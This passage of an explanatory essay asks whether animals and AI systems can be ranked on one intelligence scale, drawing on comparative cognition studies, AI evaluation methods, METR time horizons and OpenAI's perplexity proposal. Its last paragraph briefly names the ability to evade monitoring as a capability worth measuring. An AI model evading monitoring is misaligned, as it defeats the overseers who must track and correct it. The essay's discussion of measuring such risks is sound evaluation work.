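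They also argue that contextual variables should distort comparisons more when the species are more distantly related. Yet parrots and crows perform like apes on several tasks that many other birds and mammals fail. This is good evidence against equal intelligence across species, although apes, parrots and crows may also share traits that help in experiments, such as an interest in handling objects.

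The editors of the collection noted that the answer depends on what counts as a quantitative difference. Birds and primates often reach the same level eventually, but they differ in how quickly or flexibly they get there. Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ mainly in how carefully experimenters must adjust a task before the animals succeed. A monkey learns the matching rule with two shapes and a single response, while a pigeon needs three shapes and 20 pecks. It is debatable whether this makes monkeys more intelligent or only better suited to the usual form of the test.

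The clearest dissent comes from research on number. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) compares humans, macaques and crows that did nearly identical tasks in the same laboratory. Each saw a group of dots and, after a short delay, had to respond to a second group only if it had the same number. Nieder measured their precision by the Weber fraction, the smallest difference they could detect divided by the number itself. A fraction of 0.5 means, roughly, that a subject could just tell 10 dots from 15.

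| Task | Crows | Macaques | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 dots shown together | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested |
| 4 to 30 dots shown together | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 to 4 dots shown one after another | 0.59 | 0.31 | not tested |

Lower figures are better, so the macaques beat the crows every time. But each figure for crows or macaques comes from only two animals, and Nieder notes that the test with larger numbers did not force the crows to be as precise. The humans saw the dots too briefly to count them and did no better than the macaques. At least for this skill, that result fits Macphail's idea that people owe their advantage to language.

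Nieder also claims a qualitative difference, since only some primates and birds have learned to pick out any given number on demand. He predicts that amphibians and reptiles never will. Macphail would have replied that nobody can yet tell whether these animals lack the ability or researchers have not found the right way to test them.

### The case for general intelligence

Even if species differ in intellect, they may not form a single ranking unless some common ability affects their scores on many tasks. The psychologist Hans Eysenck complained in his 1987 commentary on Macphail that nobody had properly checked whether animals' scores on different tests are correlated, as people's are.

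This takes more animals than researchers usually have. Lloyd Humphreys, another commentator, calculated that if the true correlation between two tasks were 0.2, which is typical of single items in human intelligence tests, the correlation measured in about 100 animals could easily fall anywhere between 0.01 and 0.40. Rats bred for maze skill in one famous experiment later proved no better than other rats at most other tasks, but that comparison used only ten rats of each kind.

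With more evidence available, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) argued in *The evolution of general intelligence* that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, though they wanted further tests of whether the shared factor really was intelligence. They distinguished general intelligence within a species (*g*) from differences in general ability between species (*G*). Only *G* would support ranking species on a ladder. For example, some mice may be better than others at everything, but we couldn't infer from this how mice compare with rats.

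Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson looked for differences of the second kind in 2006. They pooled published results from many primates on tasks such as tool use and reversal learning. Some groups did better than others across the tasks, with great apes ahead, and there was little sign that any group was especially good at one kind of task. A general ability would produce this pattern, and would largely remove the problem of how to weight different tests. However, the comparison covers only primates, and human experimenters may find it easier to design suitable tests for apes than for lemurs.

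In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues ran a broader study, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks meant to measure self-control. The psychologist Jean Piaget had used the first task with babies. National Geographic's *this is how you study the evolution of animal intelligence* explains that babies under ten months who have repeatedly found a toy under one box keep looking there, even after watching someone move it to another. MacLean's team used food instead of a toy. In the second task, animals learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then swapped it for a transparent one, so the animals had to resist reaching straight for the food they could see.

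Species with larger brains scored higher. Absolute brain volume predicted scores considerably better than brain size relative to body size, the measure Greenberg had favoured. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but those living in larger groups did not.

Bastos and Taylor doubt that the tasks measured the same thing in every species. Birds may do badly when food is moved because they do not naturally follow human hands. New Caledonian crows scored poorly at first, but after being trained to watch hands they did about as well as great apes. It is also unclear whether self-control is a single ability, since dogs that do well on one test of it do not reliably do well on others.

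In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave ravens the cylinder task, and the birds did as well as great apes despite having far smaller brains. This result undermines brain volume as a measure of intelligence, but not the idea of a ranking, because someone who believes in a general scale could move ravens up it.

A later study, *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2021), provides better evidence for one general intelligence. It analysed how precisely 672 animals from 33 species of birds and mammals could tell quantities apart. Even after allowing for shared ancestry, species with higher scores for general cognitive ability tended to be more precise, as did those with more densely packed neurons in the cortex.

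### "Not one cognition"

Correlations like these do not show that a single ability causes them. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reply to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in the title of another reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Animals in good health, for example, might do better on every test even if each test required a separate ability. Whether a single ability exists matters a great deal to anyone who says that one species scores higher because it has more of some underlying intelligence, but it matters less to someone who only wants to rank species, since a reliable overall score would be enough.

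Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, deny that skill in one area implies skill in others. They discuss chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows, each of which is highly skilled in one area and poor in others that researchers often assume go with it. They also collect cases of animals outperforming humans. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, lists navigation, pattern recognition and waiting for a better reward among these. The cleaner wrasse that beat primates at a foraging task are also consistent with uneven abilities, as are the reed warblers Dornhaus describes in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*. Reed warblers can spot a cuckoo's egg that looks almost exactly like their own, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like theirs.

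Such cases rule out a ranking in which the higher species does better on every task, but they are compatible with general intelligence, which requires only that abilities tend to go together. Tall people are heavier on average, for example, even though some short people outweigh them. Because these three species were chosen for their uneven abilities, we can't infer from them how uneven most species are.

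Bräuer and colleagues advise researchers to expect "multiple cognitions until proven otherwise". This is a default assumption, like Macphail's null hypothesis, and it faces the same difficulty. A failure to show that abilities go together across vertebrates may mean that they do not, or that hardly anyone has given the same wide range of tests to enough species. Among primates, where Deaner and colleagues had many tasks to compare, the evidence favours a general difference. MacLean and colleagues tested a far wider range of animals, but on only two tasks.

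## Ranking AI alongside animals and humans

People now rank AI systems as well as animals, usually by asking whether a system is above or below "human level". De Waal discussed AI in relation to emotions rather than rank in an interview that Skeptic published in November 2024, eight months after his death. He thought AI developers were interested in emotions because they organise behaviour flexibly. Fear prepares an animal's body to act, and the animal then uses cognition to decide whether to flee, fight or hide. He was not sure that anyone would ever construct the feelings that accompany emotions.

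Other researchers have applied the methods of comparative cognition to AI. By 2019, when *The Animal-AI Environment* appeared, some were already looking to animal experiments, such as mazes that test rats' memory for places, for ways to test artificial agents. More recent work concentrates on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It includes *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) and *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* by Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar case in a keynote lecture in December 2025, written up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*. All of these researchers are mainly concerned with how to test AI properly, so readers largely have to infer what their work implies about a ladder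 of minds.

### Crediting a system with too little or too much

Voudouris and colleagues warn that a badly designed test can hide an ability a system has or suggest one it lacks. Dogs illustrate the first error. In early studies, they did poorly on the hidden-food test that lemurs fail, in which an experimenter moves the food inside a container, and researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container distracted the dogs, so they followed it instead of the food. Several other tests now suggest that dogs do have the ability.

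Language models had a similar problem with arithmetic. Before a model receives text, software divides it into tokens, groups of characters that often occur together. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, while a long number is split into pieces that don't line up with its hundreds and thousands. Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models did much better at arithmetic once researchers reduced this problem.

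The classic example of the second error is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. He could do this even when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. By 1907, as Mitchell recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found that Hans could not answer if the questioner did not know the answer or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried.

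Voudouris and colleagues point to AI image-recognition systems that sometimes identified objects more accurately than people. Researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make these systems fail, which suggested that the systems relied on textures and patterns. The study they cite is from 2019, so it is weak evidence of how well current models recognize objects.

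Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, call the two errors "Artificial Mind Blindness" and "Artificial Mind Projection". Correcting one can lead to the other. Goldman-Rakic and Preuss complained that animal researchers altered a test until the animal passed, and someone who keeps rewording a question until a model gets it right is open to the same criticism.

### Mitchell's six principles

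Mitchell's first principle is to be aware of our tendency to see human traits in anything that behaves a little like us. The second is to design control experiments that test for simpler explanations. Researchers should also vary the test items, investigate how a system reaches its answers, and ask whether its failures have causes unrelated to the ability being tested. Finally, they should study the system's errors and publish negative results.

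Mitchell illustrates the second principle with research on babies. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden circle struggle to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up in one scene, and a square pushed it down in another. Almost all the infants then reached for the triangle, apparently because they preferred helpers. But in 2012 Damian Scarf and his colleagues noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When they made the circle bounce in the other scene instead, infants preferred the character that had pushed it down. The first team disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for helpers. Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely test one another's conclusions so persistently.

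GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, had matched or beaten people on a test of analogies. In one problem, the test-taker had to say what "pqrs" should become if "abc" changes to "abd". When Mitchell and Martha Lewis rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models in the study did much worse.

A 2025 experiment by Mitchell's group showed both kinds of error. The researchers gave people and three models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which they had to work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. Some of the models' other rules depended on the numbers used as colour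 codes, which had nothing to do with the puzzle. Their scores therefore overstated how well they grasped the intended ideas. When the models received pictures instead, they did badly, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

Newer models have largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025, so these results do not show what AI can do now. But a higher score alone would not show that a model had used the intended rule.

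### A reasoning test for GPT-4o

Mitchell built partly on five principles from Rane and colleagues, who tried them out on transitive inference. An example of transitive inference is concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Researchers have tested this ability in many animals, from primates to insects, and most pass, according to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* (2026).

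Rane and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In the first experiment, they stated the order of seven items in words or with the symbol ">", then asked about pairs of those items. Some lists ranked animals correctly by size, some reversed the true order, and some used random strings of characters.

In the second experiment they removed the words that expressed an order, as they would have to for a pigeon. GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one and learned whether it was correct. If the seven words are A to G, A was always correct against B, B against C, and so on. After 60 such trials, the researchers asked it to choose between words it had never seen together, such as B and F. Each had been correct in some pairs and wrong in others, so the model could not succeed just by picking a word that had always won. The draft they submitted for review gives these results,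 where guessing would score about 50 per cent:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals listed in the correct order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals listed in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| New pairs after learning by trial and error | 40% |

GPT-4o learned the original pairs within three to five trials, so it could follow the task. Rane and colleagues conclude that it lacked a general ability for transitive inference. That may be too strong, because nothing in the second experiment implied that the words formed an order. Pairs don't always form one. For example, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock does not beat paper.

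This evidence also doesn't justify ranking pigeons above GPT-4o as reasoners. Rane and colleagues note that some models of transitive inference rely only on associative learning, so an animal might choose B over F without working anything out. They recommend calling such behaviour "functional" until researchers know what produces it. Meerkats, for instance, bring injured prey to young pups and switch to livelier prey as the pups grow, which is functional teaching whether or not they understand what the pups know.

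GPT-4o is now an old model. Given their results in mathematics, its successors can very likely reason from A to B to C, but researchers would have to rerun the test to learn how they handle the trial-and-error version.

### Which objections to the ladder apply to AI

Hodos and Campbell's argument from descent does not apply to AI systems, which have no place on the phylogenetic tree, so ranking one above a crow is not a mistake about ancestry. Successive models from one company are closer to a ladder than any series of living animals, since developers usually build each one to outperform the last. But the order of those models does not show where any of them stands relative to a crow.

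De Waal's objection to unfair tests also applies to AI. Long numbers put early language models at a disadvantage in roughly the way that flat strings did gibbons. But de Waal worried mainly that anthropocentric tests make animals look less able than they are, and such tests can also make AI look more able than it is. Mitchell points out that models may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. An exam that measures understanding in a student may therefore measure something else in a model.

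Rane and colleagues answer the objection that language models are too unlike living things to compare with them. They argue that animal researchers already study extremely diverse forms of intelligence and have found methods that work across them. This is a good reason to borrow the methods, but it doesn't show that all these forms of intelligence belong on one scale.

Contextual variables, which Macphail thought nobody could rule out in animals, should be easier to deal with in AI. Repeating a test under many conditions, as Bitterman proposed, is slow with animals, which can get full or lose interest. A researcher can give one model thousands of versions of a question in a day, but could still miss the version that would have revealed an ability.

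The argument from ways of life is harder to apply to AI. It relies on natural selection, which did not shape language models, so it applies only if training has a similar role to an environment. There is some evidence that it does. Mitchell describes a study in which GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was a sequence of words that rarely appears in text, and compares this to modern humans keeping biases from their early evolution. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method is harder to use where success is ill-defined, and that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment.

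A nutcracker's unusual memory for places evolved because it was useful, much as a model develops the abilities its training rewards. The comparison is limited, because developers can add a new kind of problem to a model's training whenever they like. A weakness caused by training may last only a few months, so it would be unwise to treat it as part of the model's nature.

AI also bears on Macphail's view that associative learning could not produce human grammar. Language models write grammatically after being trained to predict text, without anyone building in the rules. This weakens the claim that general learning processes could never be enough, but it doesn't show how children learn grammar, since they hear far less language than a model is trained on.

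### Measuring AI against people

Even if none of the older objections ruled out a common scale, someone would have to build one. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, by Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), is the most careful attempt. They criticise comparisons with "human level" that rely on whichever people were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, and want to use the world's population as the reference.

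They use 18 scales for different kinds of ability and knowledge. A problem's level depends on how few people can solve it. If *p* is the proportion of people who would succeed, the level is −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), so at level 2 one person in B² succeeds. An earlier version assumed that B was 10 on every scale, so one person in 100 would reach level 2. When Romero and colleagues estimated B from human test results, they got about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume (how much material a task involves), so the same level had not been equally rare on every scale. On those figures, about one person in 26 would reach level 2 in knowledge, but only one in 1,000 in volume.

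This calibration partly solves the problem of units raised earlier. It does not supply weights for combining the 18 scales into one, and Romero and colleagues do not claim that it does. They found that current AI stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities, which describes a profile rather than an overall rank.

The calibration is also still rough. Nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers used language models to estimate how everyone would do from the scores of particular groups. When they checked this method on groups within existing data, the average error was three to four percentage points for a set of reasoning tests but 12 to 16 for an international test of school mathematics and science. On the comprehension scale, B was close to 1, meaning that supposedly harder problems were barely more difficult for people. Animals could not take the tests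 because every problem is in writing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the method. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

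The exact time horizons depend on how long people really take to do the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, so the evidence of rapid progress is much firmer than the estimate of any one horizon.

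Time horizons give a real ranking, but mainly on software tasks. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Romero and colleagues welcome hours of human work as a unit, but do not think it yet provides one measure across different kinds of thinking.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

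OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure that does not depend on human performance. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested using it to help set limits on how intelligent AI systems become. Later, in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

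Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A model that always gave the correct next token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have 1. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss, where lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

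Pachocki argues that the many techniques developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. This is close to saying that a single general ability underlies a model's various skills. If so, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be a far simpler basis for an overall ranking than anything available for animals.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic also scores models on an index of overall capability. The following figures, all for older OpenAI models, appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post:

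| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 ranks first by loss but third by capability. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different capabilities. Loss therefore ranks models by how well they predict text, which is only part of what makes them useful or dangerous. Ivanov (2026) estimates the size of that part in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as it did for the best such models overall.

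Loss cannot be used to rank models from different companies either, because each company measures it on its own private code. Kaplan adds that developers could change their loss figures by adjusting how they train or test a model. A limit on loss might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

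### Uneven abilities can still be very high

A model that cannot design a useful test for METR may still solve open problems in mathematics. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models had begun to do so by November 2026.

These achievements do not put AI above people on every ability, so in a partial order neither ranks above the other. This is not reassuring, because a partial order gives the same result whether two systems are weak in different ways or one is far ahead on most abilities and behind on a few.

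A system also doesn't need to surpass people at everything to be dangerous. A model that was very good at breaking into computers could do great harm even if it was poor at judging philosophical arguments. Anyone worried about a particular danger needs to know about the abilities that would cause it. Kaplan's post therefore proposes several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Two models with the same overall score could differ greatly in how well they evade monitoring.
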